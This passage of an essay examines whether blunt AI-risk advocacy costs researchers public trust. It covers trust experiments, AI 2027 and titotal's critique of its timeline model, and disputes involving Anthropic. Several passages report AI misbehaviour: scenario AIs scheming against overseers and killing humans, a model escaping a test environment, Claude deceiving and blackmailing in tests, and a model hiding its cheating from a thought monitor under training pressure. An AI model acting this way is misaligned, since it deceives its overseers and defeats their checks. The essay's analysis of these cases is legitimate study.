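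*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment with a similar pattern. Climate scientists who wrote opinion pieces recommending education campaigns had more credibility than scientists who only gave information. This advantage disappeared when they recommended regulation.

Thürmer and colleagues also ran two experiments in the United States. In the first, 491 people read statements by two environmental scientists. One spoke to newspapers and gave television interviews "as a neutral expert". The other belonged to activist groups, attended rallies, wrote to politicians, and did not see "a strong divide" between research and activism. The activist's attitude is close to the one critics of mixed essays object to. In the second experiment, 636 people compared a scientist who only taught and did research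 with one who had been arrested at a protest to block trains.

| What people rated | Scale | Activist | Non-activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: competence | 1–7 | 5.44 | 5.65 |
| Experiment 1: hypocrisy | 1–7 | 2.95 | 2.77 |
| Experiment 1: agreement with the statement | 1–7 | 5.35 | 5.43 |
| Experiment 2: expertise | 1–7 | 5.42 | 6.24 |
| Experiment 2: hypocrisy | 1–7 | 2.49 | 1.75 |
| Experiment 2: credibility of the findings | 0–10 | 6.71 | 8.15 |
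| Experiment 2: trust in other scientists in the field | 1–7 | 5.13 | 5.52 |

The scientist who openly mixed research and activism was rated about a fifth of a point less competent, and the difference in agreement is small enough to be chance. Getting arrested hurt the scientist's reputation much more, and did some harm to the reputations of colleagues who had done nothing. People still rated the arrested scientist well above the middle of the scale. In both experiments, the activists' ratings fell most among people with little trust in science, the people an advocate most needs to win over.

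The design may exaggerate these losses. Everyone rated an activist and a non-activist in turn, which invites comparison, whereas someone who comes across "AGI Ruin" has no neutral version to compare it with. In the second experiment, the activist organized protests, broke the law and urged people to take "drastic action", so the results can't show which of these put people off.

The benefits of activism may be small too. In Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), *Out of the labs and into the streets*, 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part in it. Taking part did not make the scientist less credible than endorsing it, but neither action reduced support for drilling. The study had no version in which a scientist stayed out of the dispute, so it couldn't measure whether endorsing the protest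 made the scientist less credible.

People tend to welcome scientists into politics when pollsters ask in general terms. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* reports that, among 71,922 respondents, majorities in most of the countries wanted scientists to engage more in society and policymaking. Americans are more divided. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 67 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates. People who support such involvement in principle may still turn against a scientist who recommends something they dislike.

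### *Nature* endorses a president

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested the endorsement's effect the following summer on 4,260 Americans. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the answers of people who preferred Biden with those of people who preferred Donald Trump.

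Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. They rated it 0.85 standard deviations lower on how well informed it was and 0.63 lower on impartiality. Biden supporters rated it only 0.11 higher on how well informed it was. The gap between the two camps on that measure was 0.39 standard deviations among people who had read about the design and about 1.35 among those who had read about the endorsement.

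Zhang also measured behavior by offering participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, at a time when Delta was spreading. Of the Trump supporters who had read about the design, 37 percent asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23 percent of those who knew about the endorsement. Knowing about the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, though by much less, and Zhang found little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

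Zhang cautions that the experiment shows only how news of an endorsement can affect people who have just read it, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Zhang also couldn't say whether the journal would have lost as much trust by criticizing Trump's handling of the pandemic without endorsing his opponent.

Before the experiment began, participants guessed how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who thought an endorsement not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure there had been one. Zhang infers that people treated the endorsement as news about the journal, and that it mattered less to those who had already formed their opinion of *Nature*.

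### How far these results apply to AI essays

The finding about surprise is probably the most useful one for AI. MIRI says openly that it wants governments to shut down frontier AI development, so a reader who knows this has little reason to be surprised when Yudkowsky argues for it. A university laboratory or government institute known for neutrality could lose much more trust by publishing the same essay. This is a guess based on one experiment on one journal, but it fits Pielke's warning about advocates who pretend to be reporting the science.

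Endorsing a candidate is also different from recommending a policy. Zhang thinks this explains why *Nature* lost so much trust and Dr. Wilson so little. Most AI essays are closer to Wilson's posts, since they recommend treaties, audits or slowdowns and rarely tell anyone how to vote. Those recommendations could come to resemble an endorsement if one American party adopted the cause and the other opposed it.

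The biggest difference is that none of the climate experiments had a scientist announce that everyone was very likely to die. A reader who dislikes a recommendation may question the author's motives, but one who finds a prediction absurd may question the author's judgment about everything else, including the technical points. But readers who come to share the fear may admire the author for saying so early. The experiments can't show which reaction is more common.

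### Experiments on warnings about AI

Critics of existential-risk essays often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none.

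The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The fear that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms has little support from these results, which cover only the effect of reading a few headlines.

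Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI regulation, but not trust in the person giving the warning. Their headlines had no author for readers to trust. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in content.

To find out which warnings make people act, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth and can't connect an AI takeover with their own lives. They expect that a message as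 stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention and then make them dismiss it.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested how the messages ranked, but not the explanation for the ranking. Their method can only show that one message beats another, so people may have found the extinction messages persuasive and the ones about jobs even more so. It also compares topics rather than degrees of bluntness. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public and were looking for the messages that would do that best. But an author who believes extinction is the main danger can't switch to writing about children's mental health without doing what Soares calls cowardly.

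A speaker can raise both present problems and future catastrophes, and the order may matter. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The case for safety rules that appealed to men and women in both groups began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. This compresses into a single message the gradual approach that Soares thinks there may be no time for. But focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for a message that persuades people, which might not leave them well informed.

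In 2024 AI Impacts tested individual arguments on about 500 people. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the arguments that most raised people's estimates of the risk from AI were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. The argument that many experts are worried did worst, although people worried about AI use it constantly in public. This counts against Soares's suggestion of asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates don't. An expert's conclusion may be good evidence, as defenders of candor argue, and still not persuade strangers.

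Persuading people that extinction is likely may not make them treat it as urgent either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent considered it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Of all voters, 25 percent considered extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. That is roughly 7 percent of those who considered extinction likely, hardly more than the 6 percent of all voters who named AI. Some of the voters who expect extinction but don't prioritize AI may believe that nothing can be done, and others may have given the pollster an answer that they don't act on.

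None of these experiments compares a blunt warning with a moderate one about the same danger. Researchers could do this by giving four groups of readers the same technical argument and varying what follows it: no forecast, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, near-certainty, or near-certainty with a call for a shutdown. They could then ask readers whether they want another article by the same author, as Zhang did with *Nature*, to see whether the additions made people less willing to read that author again.

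### How people received *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. The title states the book's conclusion, and the text argues for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. Most of the advance praise that Soares cites came from people with some connection to him or Yudkowsky, so independent reviews are better evidence of whether the book's advocacy reduced outsiders' trust.

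Some of them objected to the argument. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, complained in "More Was Possible" that the book's claim that humanity gets only one try depends on a sudden jump in AI ability, which the book doesn't argue for. The philosopher Will MacAskill thought the book relied too heavily on the comparison with human evolution. Both take the risks of AI seriously, and their objections would apply equally to a dry academic paper with the same premises. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, objected more to the book's style and ridiculed its parables. Collier also disliked much of the writing.

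Collier and MacAskill engaged with the book's reasoning despite its title, much as Christiano had with "AGI Ruin". But reviewers finish books because it is their job. Readers who saw the title, took the authors for cranks and did not read the book left no record, and they matter most to the question of trust.

The closest thing to a measurement of the book's effect on opinion comes from a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. He summarized the argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carry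 on largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change. The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and 2 lowered them.

So a blunt warning of extinction did not drive this audience away. But people who dislike such warnings were unlikely to attend, and the survey had no comparison group that heard a milder talk. Participants gave their second answers in the same room shortly after the first, knowing what the speaker hoped for. The speaker, Soares, was also an author of the paper. Newcomers and experts differed as one would expect if the talk persuaded people who didn't know the objections, but two experts are too few to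 establish this. Nobody asked the audience whether they trusted Soares more or less than before.

### Jack Clark and David Sacks

Experiments average over hundreds of people, but in politics one powerful critic can matter more than the average. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that people find real creatures when they turn on the light. He said he was both optimistic and deeply afraid, and pointed to signs that Anthropic's newest model could tell when people were testing it.

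David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering as a strategy for regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. He also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting startups.

Sacks had some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic had just supported SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and big companies can usually afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones. A company that calls its product frightening is also telling customers that the product is powerful. Clark found the attack perplexing. Amodei replied that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about startups, but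 it doesn't dispel the suspicion that Anthropic benefits from looking like the responsible company.

Researchers with nothing to sell face similar doubts. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 survey in which only 23 percent of American adults thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. An AI company executive has a more obvious conflict of interest, and admitting to fear doesn't remove it.

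Clark's essay was easy for Sacks to attack because it showed both the fear and the company's interest. Sacks responded to the motive and did not address the observation about the model. If Clark had published that observation in a technical report, Sacks would have had less to quote. But Sacks also objected to Anthropic's lobbying, and would have done so even if Clark had written nothing.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

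The second case began on November 25, when Mills (2026) reported in the news story *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills also mentioned Amodei's earlier remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

Predicting a handover is different from recommending one, and many people who warn about AI expect a handover and dread it. The employees in the story apparently believed, to some degree, both that it will happen and that it should, which made it easy to treat their forecast as a plan. One version of the headline went further and called the idea Anthropic's vision, although the story was about some of its staff.

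Executives at Anthropic's rivals presented themselves as defenders of human control. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control", though neither named Anthropic.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and as insisting that AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI that governs people, which he opposes, from AI that does particular jobs. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026) gives his examples of such jobs as driving a car, designing a cancer drug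 and writing software, where he thinks more freedom for AI would often save lives. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and "surrendering free will" is a poor description of letting a computer drive. But The Straits Times notes that he did not address his own earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story. The critics also had a serious point, because the public has good reason to want to know if the people who build these systems think AI should eventually make many of humanity's decisions. Competitors objected, but so did Zvi Mowshowitz, who has no rival model to sell and published his own case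 against such plans in December.

Both disputes show that opponents will use a frank statement if they can. Sacks treated a confession of fear as a sales technique, and Anthropic's rivals treated a view held by some of its employees as a political program. Neither dispute shows how much trust researchers lose on average by being frank. Nobody measured public trust in Anthropic before and after, and Wang and Altman were competing with a company that had sold shares to the public the week before. Reporters also have little reason to write about the many frank statements that nobody attacks.

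Keeping quiet might not have protected Anthropic in November, since most people learned of its employees' views from a reporter. If the employees had first published those views themselves, and said which changes they expected, which they wanted and which decisions they had in mind, critics would have found it harder to present their own guesses as the employees' views.

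## Whether labels, separate documents and disclosed interests solve the problem

A writer who fears that readers will mistake a forecast for a plan can label it a forecast, put the recommendations in another document, and disclose any interest in the outcome. If these measures worked, authors could keep publishing everything they believe without the harm that critics of mixed essays worry about. "AI 2027" is a good test of the first two measures because its authors tried to separate predictions from recommendations, and almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

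### What the AI 2027 team kept apart

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story about OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models early in 2027. By March the company has a "superhuman coder", which does the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply, and by December it has superintelligence. In between, researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo to *The New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

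AI 2027, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, has two endings. In the race ending, the company's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, the AIs gradually take over the economy, and in mid-2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer kind of system. The company has only a few months to check whether the change worked, but the new system turns out to be safe and humans stay in control.

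*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, says in the introduction to its web edition that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the authors' goal is accuracy. Five supplements on the website cover computing power, timelines, the speed of progress once a superhuman coder exists, the goals AIs might have, and security.

The label doesn't fully solve the problem. In a box beside the choice of endings, the authors say they don't endorse many of the decisions in either one, but do think slowing down is better than racing. They therefore state a preference while denying that they are giving advice. The introduction to the PDF edition also omits the sentence about not recommending anything.

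The word "prediction" also covers claims that the authors hold with very different degrees of confidence. In the podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that they tried to say what was most likely on the big questions and then had to fill in details that were individually improbable. He recalls giving the AIs' particular goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The event readers are most likely to remember from the likelier ending is the killing of all humans. Lifland thinks it less than 50 percent likely that a misaligned AI would do this, and says many of the authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario.

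Lifland also told AXRP that the team chose a story partly because people find stories more pressing than abstract arguments. They wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident, and partly to appeal to a wider range of readers. These motives are reasonable, but they concern the effect on readers, which a writer aiming only for accuracy wouldn't need to consider.

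### titotal checks the timeline

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined AI 2027's timelines supplement and the roughly 300 lines of code behind it. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) concentrates on the forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive. One of the team's two methods extends the trend in "time horizon", which is roughly how long a human takes to do the tasks an AI can complete 80 percent of the time.

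The simulations start in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and, in the central case, a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Each forecaster gave about 40 percent of the weight to a curve on which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. An infinite number of them add up to only

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Even if AIs in 2025 could manage only tasks that take a human a nanosecond, and a superhuman coder had to manage tasks that take a trillion years, the curve would still reach that level before the end of 2029. titotal accepts that such a curve could be a useful approximation for a short period, but found little evidence for choosing it. Another curve that fits the past data about equally well gives a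 horizon of a few months in 2030.

The link between the documents also caused problems. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo had shared a graph from the website and compared new AI systems with its rising line. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the model had not produced the line, which was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Comparing new systems with the line therefore did not test the model, though some people thought it did.

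In the second method, the write-up fits a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation uses dates the forecasters chose themselves. titotal first accused the team of leaving this out, then found the dates in a table and withdrew the word "falsehood". titotal still thought most readers would assume the fitted curve affected the result.

titotal suspects that the combination of a gripping story and research that looked rigorous made "AI 2027" so successful. If so, putting the technical material in a separate document didn't only help readers check it. It also gave the story authority with people who never opened the supplement. Yet titotal could find the faults because the team had published its code, and nobody can do the same for the near-certainty in "AGI Ruin".

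The supplement also influenced the story's dates less than its position suggests. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2027 when the team began writing, but had moved later by the time they published. According to Lifland, the story drew on the forecasts of computing power and AI goals, while the timelines forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning. He also said that moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. In a note added to the website in November 2025, the team said that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

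### The reply and the revisions

In December 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They had offered a bounty for criticism, and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing one bug titotal found pushed back the median arrival of the superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together moved the time-horizon method's forecast from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings, and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

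They rejected most of the other criticisms. They defended the disputed curve by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so growth must speed up at some point. They now thought they should have given such curves more weight. They also said that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, because people have to act on some guess anyway. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, is guessing what AI will do to the profession, even without a numerical forecast.

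That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't justify how much readers trusted it. Lifland himself didn't fully trust it. The model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of titotal's post but thought some of its demands went too far, and he objected to the word "bad" in the title. Some readers found the title too combative, even though the post was about lines of code.

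The team has kept revising its forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an "automated coder", a slightly lower milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The model was still very sensitive to its assumptions. METR is the research group that measures time horizons, and its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the team's new model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

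In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the authors no longer relied on time horizons alone and added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. They also estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in "AI 2027". That is a respectable result for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, though the authors graded it themselves. They considered their section on China in mid-2026 more of a miss, because the Chinese government didn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects.

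In the same update, the authors correct a more basic ambiguity. They admit they had not made clear whether they were forecasting what will happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Some had been assuming the second, while their documents implied the first. They write that all their dates will now assume AI goes as fast as is technically feasible. A senator needs to know this, because a forecast that assumes no government intervention can't be a reason to think intervention is futile.

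### What Vance took from it

Vice President J.D. Vance is the most powerful known reader of "AI 2027". In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome about religion, immigration and AI (Metacast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Vance said he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

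In the race ending of AI 2027, officials share Vance's worry about China. They vote to keep using Agent-4 because China is only two months behind, and nearly everyone dies. The authors say they wrote that ending because it seemed most plausible to them. They think slowing down would be the better choice, but a reader can just as easily be persuaded by the officials' argument about China.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what the interview meant. One thought Kokotajlo had mostly failed, because people had generally taken "AI 2027" as a recommendation despite the label, and as a cautionary tale about competition with China. Another thought it remarkable that a vice president would even discuss a pause, given how long Washington has seen new technology as a contest with China. Vance probably held his view of China before he read the scenario, so his answer can't show what the scenario changed.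 It does show that the label settled very little, because a politician who accepts a forecast still has to decide what to do about it, and will supply his own recommendation if the forecast comes without one.

### A recommendation in its own document

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) correctly reported the document as a call to slow down.

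Separating the forecast from the plan makes both clearer, and someone who rejects the plan can still use the forecast. But the plan also contains predictions. Its authors say it is plausible enough to aim for, which is a judgment about how governments will behave. Lifland told AXRP that in 2025, when they were writing the slowdown ending, they tried to give humanity more than a few months to solve alignment but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Their recommendation now depends on a much longer delay. A reader of the new plan asked why political leaders would share the safety community's view of AI by 2028, and why the American government wouldn't simply take over the companies. The authors still need to answer these questions, even though they label the scenario a recommendation.

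### Reviewing evidence without giving advice

The International AI Safety Report goes much further than either scenario in separating evidence from policy. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. They reviewed what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and which methods might reduce them, but recommended no policies. The second edition, published in February 2026, also recommends no policies and concentrates on risks from the most advanced AI abilities.

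The 2025 edition reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, while governments that wait for proof may act too late. The writers leave the choice to officials.

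Countries that disagree about regulation can therefore use the same report. A minister who opposes new rules can accept its account of how models behave in tests without seeming to join a campaign. Bengio, the report's chairman, has called for a pause on the most powerful systems, and the AI 2027 website carries his endorsement, but he did both under his own name. A suspicious reader may still wonder whether his worries influenced the choice of evidence, but can follow the citations and see which other experts took part.

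The drawback is that officials learn the range of expert opinion but not how many experts hold each view, or what the writers would do in a minister's place. Soares would count both as information, and they may be the most useful part for an official with an hour to spare. Large panels may also share the bias toward "least drama" that Brysse and colleagues described in climate assessments. They are slower than essayists, who can respond to news the same evening. OpenAI announced its o3 model after the experts had finished writing the first edition, so Bengio had to add a note about its results.

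A document without recommendations still involves judgment. Someone chose which risks get a chapter, and readers will reasonably infer that those are the ones to worry about.

### One point of "AGI Ruin", rewritten

A writer who wants to keep everything in one essay can separate the parts sentence by sentence. Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), a guide for analysts at what was then the Open Philanthropy Project, gives three main rules:

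- Open with a summary of the main conclusions, with links to the sections that support them.
- Say which considerations matter most to those conclusions.
- Say how confident you are in each major claim, and what kind of support you have for it.

The third rule is the most unusual. Muehlhauser lists many kinds of support, from careful study of research the author is qualified to judge, through "shallow skimming", to a vague impression from conversations or a source the author can't remember. An author may rely on any of them but must say which. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser estimated that developing a better way to measure sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million, then told readers that the estimate came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten.

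Point 27 of "AGI Ruin", on training a model against a detector of bad thoughts, is a good one to rewrite. Yudkowsky argues it briefly and well, but he doesn't say how much such training would weaken the detector. The version below applies Muehlhauser's third rule as of June 2022. Its wording, probabilities and recommendation are invented.

| Part | Rewritten point 27 |
|---|---|
| Claim | If developers train a model to avoid thoughts that a detector flags, it will have fewer bad thoughts, but the detector will miss more of those that remain. |
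| Support | A simple argument that seems robust to me: the training rewards a well-hidden bad thought as much as a harmless one. I have not looked for experiments. |
| Confidence | 95 percent that this happens to some degree in large models. 60 percent that it would make the detector useless on a system able to take over the world. The second figure is mostly intuition. |
| What would change my mind | After such training, the detector still catches bad thoughts that researchers have planted on purpose. |
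| Recommendation | Developers should keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for testing. This also assumes that they can build a good detector and afford to act on its warnings. |

The two probabilities separate judgments that the DeepMind team's single rating had combined. A reader can accept the 95 percent, reject the 60 percent and still adopt the recommendation, because keeping one detector in reserve is a small enough burden to be worthwhile even if the danger is small. The line on support also shows researchers what evidence is missing. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind, penalizing a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. That result raises confidence in the first claim, but not by much in the second, since the model was nowhere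 near able to take over the world.

The rules would show weaker support for point 38, Yudkowsky's claim that the field is making no real progress. The entry under "support" would probably be his general impression from years of reading papers and talking to researchers. That impression deserves some weight, because he has been doing this for longer than almost anyone. But readers would see that his prediction of extinction depends on it, and could take that into account.

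Rewriting all 43 points like this would have made a long list several times longer, and Yudkowsky had already failed to finish more organized versions. The guide's most thorough example, a review of a malaria charity by the charity evaluator GiveWell, has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far. A compromise would be to rewrite only the four or five points the conclusion depends on, and say which ones they are.

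Even perfect transparency about each claim wouldn't prevent an author from selecting evidence to favor one side. The clever arguer in Yudkowsky's auction could state exactly how reliable each sign is and still show the buyer only the signs that favor box B. To guard against that, an author has to say how the evidence was collected and what evidence points the other way. Muehlhauser lists the research process and possible bias among the things readers want to know, but a writer could follow the three main rules without disclosing either.

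### Authors with money at stake

Readers also want to know what an author gains by persuading them. Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that superintelligence could soon follow, and that the American government would have to secure the AI companies and eventually run AGI development itself. He disclosed in his biography on the essay's website that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. By 2025 the firm, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion.

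Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" came out in January 2026, months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He warns about AI systems that pursue their own goals, terrorists and dictators using AI, and the loss of jobs. He also recommends transparency laws for AI companies and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He names AI companies as another source of danger, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

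An interest gives readers a reason to check a claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. Readers can check some claims in an essay much more fully than others.

| Claim | How the author might benefit | How readers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: computing power and better algorithms together improve AI training about tenfold a year | Investors who agree may buy what his fund owns | Compare public estimates of chips, training runs and algorithms |
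| Aschenbrenner: continuing that trend plausibly leads to AGI by 2027 | The same | Wait. No measurement shows how much computing power AGI needs |
| Amodei: Claude has deceived and blackmailed fictional people in tests | The product seems powerful and the company frank | Repeat the published tests on models that anyone can use |
| Amodei: very powerful AI could be only one or two years away | Investors and customers may pay more | Wait. He relies partly on what he has seen inside Anthropic |
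| Amodei: companies shouldn't sell advanced chips to China | Anthropic's Chinese rivals would have less computing power | Check figures on Chinese chip production, then weigh the risks of each policy |

The claims about measurements and experiments are the easiest to trust, because a reader who doubts Aschenbrenner's motives can get the same figures from people who don't share his interests. The forecasts are harder to check. What Amodei sees inside Anthropic is probably real evidence, but only people with shares in the company can see it. The proposal to limit chip sales needs the most caution, since it would help Anthropic whether or not the danger is real. Sacks raised the same suspicion of self-interest about Clark's fears and Anthropic's support for regulation. But people with no stake in Anthropic have also called for limits on chip sales, and a reader can start with their arguments.

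Aschenbrenner's investments can also count in his favor. Someone who bets on a belief probably holds it, and large American funds have to report their US stock holdings every quarter, so anyone can see whether his fund still acts on the essay. This is good evidence he is sincere, but it doesn't show he is right. He also argued for government control of the leading AI projects, which might be against their shareholders' interests.

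Disclosure alone may not help readers as much as people expect. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. When the experimenters paid advisers for high guesses and told the volunteers about it, the advisers exaggerated more than when the payment was secret. The volunteers allowed for some of the bias, but not enough. The effect may be weaker for essayists, who have reputations to protect, unlike those advisers. But readers still need evidence they can examine, even when an essayist's biography discloses an interest.

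### Critics of catastrophe arguments mix too

People who don't fear extinction also write mixed essays. Near the start of "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that their title is a description of present AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They set a good example of clear labeling, and they openly acknowledge that one essay contains all three.

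Narayanan and Kapoor's research argument is that inventing a method, building products with it and getting organizations to change how they work are separate steps, and that the last is slow. For example, factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor also make testable predictions, such as that AI won't forecast elections much better than trained teams of people. They conclude from this that governments should make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and shouldn't try to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations.

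Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation depends on their forecast as much as Pachocki's call for slowdowns depends on his claims about monitoring. Governments have time to adapt if AI takes decades to spread, but they may not if it automates its own development in a year, as in "AI 2027". Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put a probability on catastrophe and have defended that choice at length, so readers have to infer how confident they are. They also have a reputation to protect, as Yudkowsky does after decades of warnings, because they have written a book and a newsletter criticizing exaggerated claims about AI.

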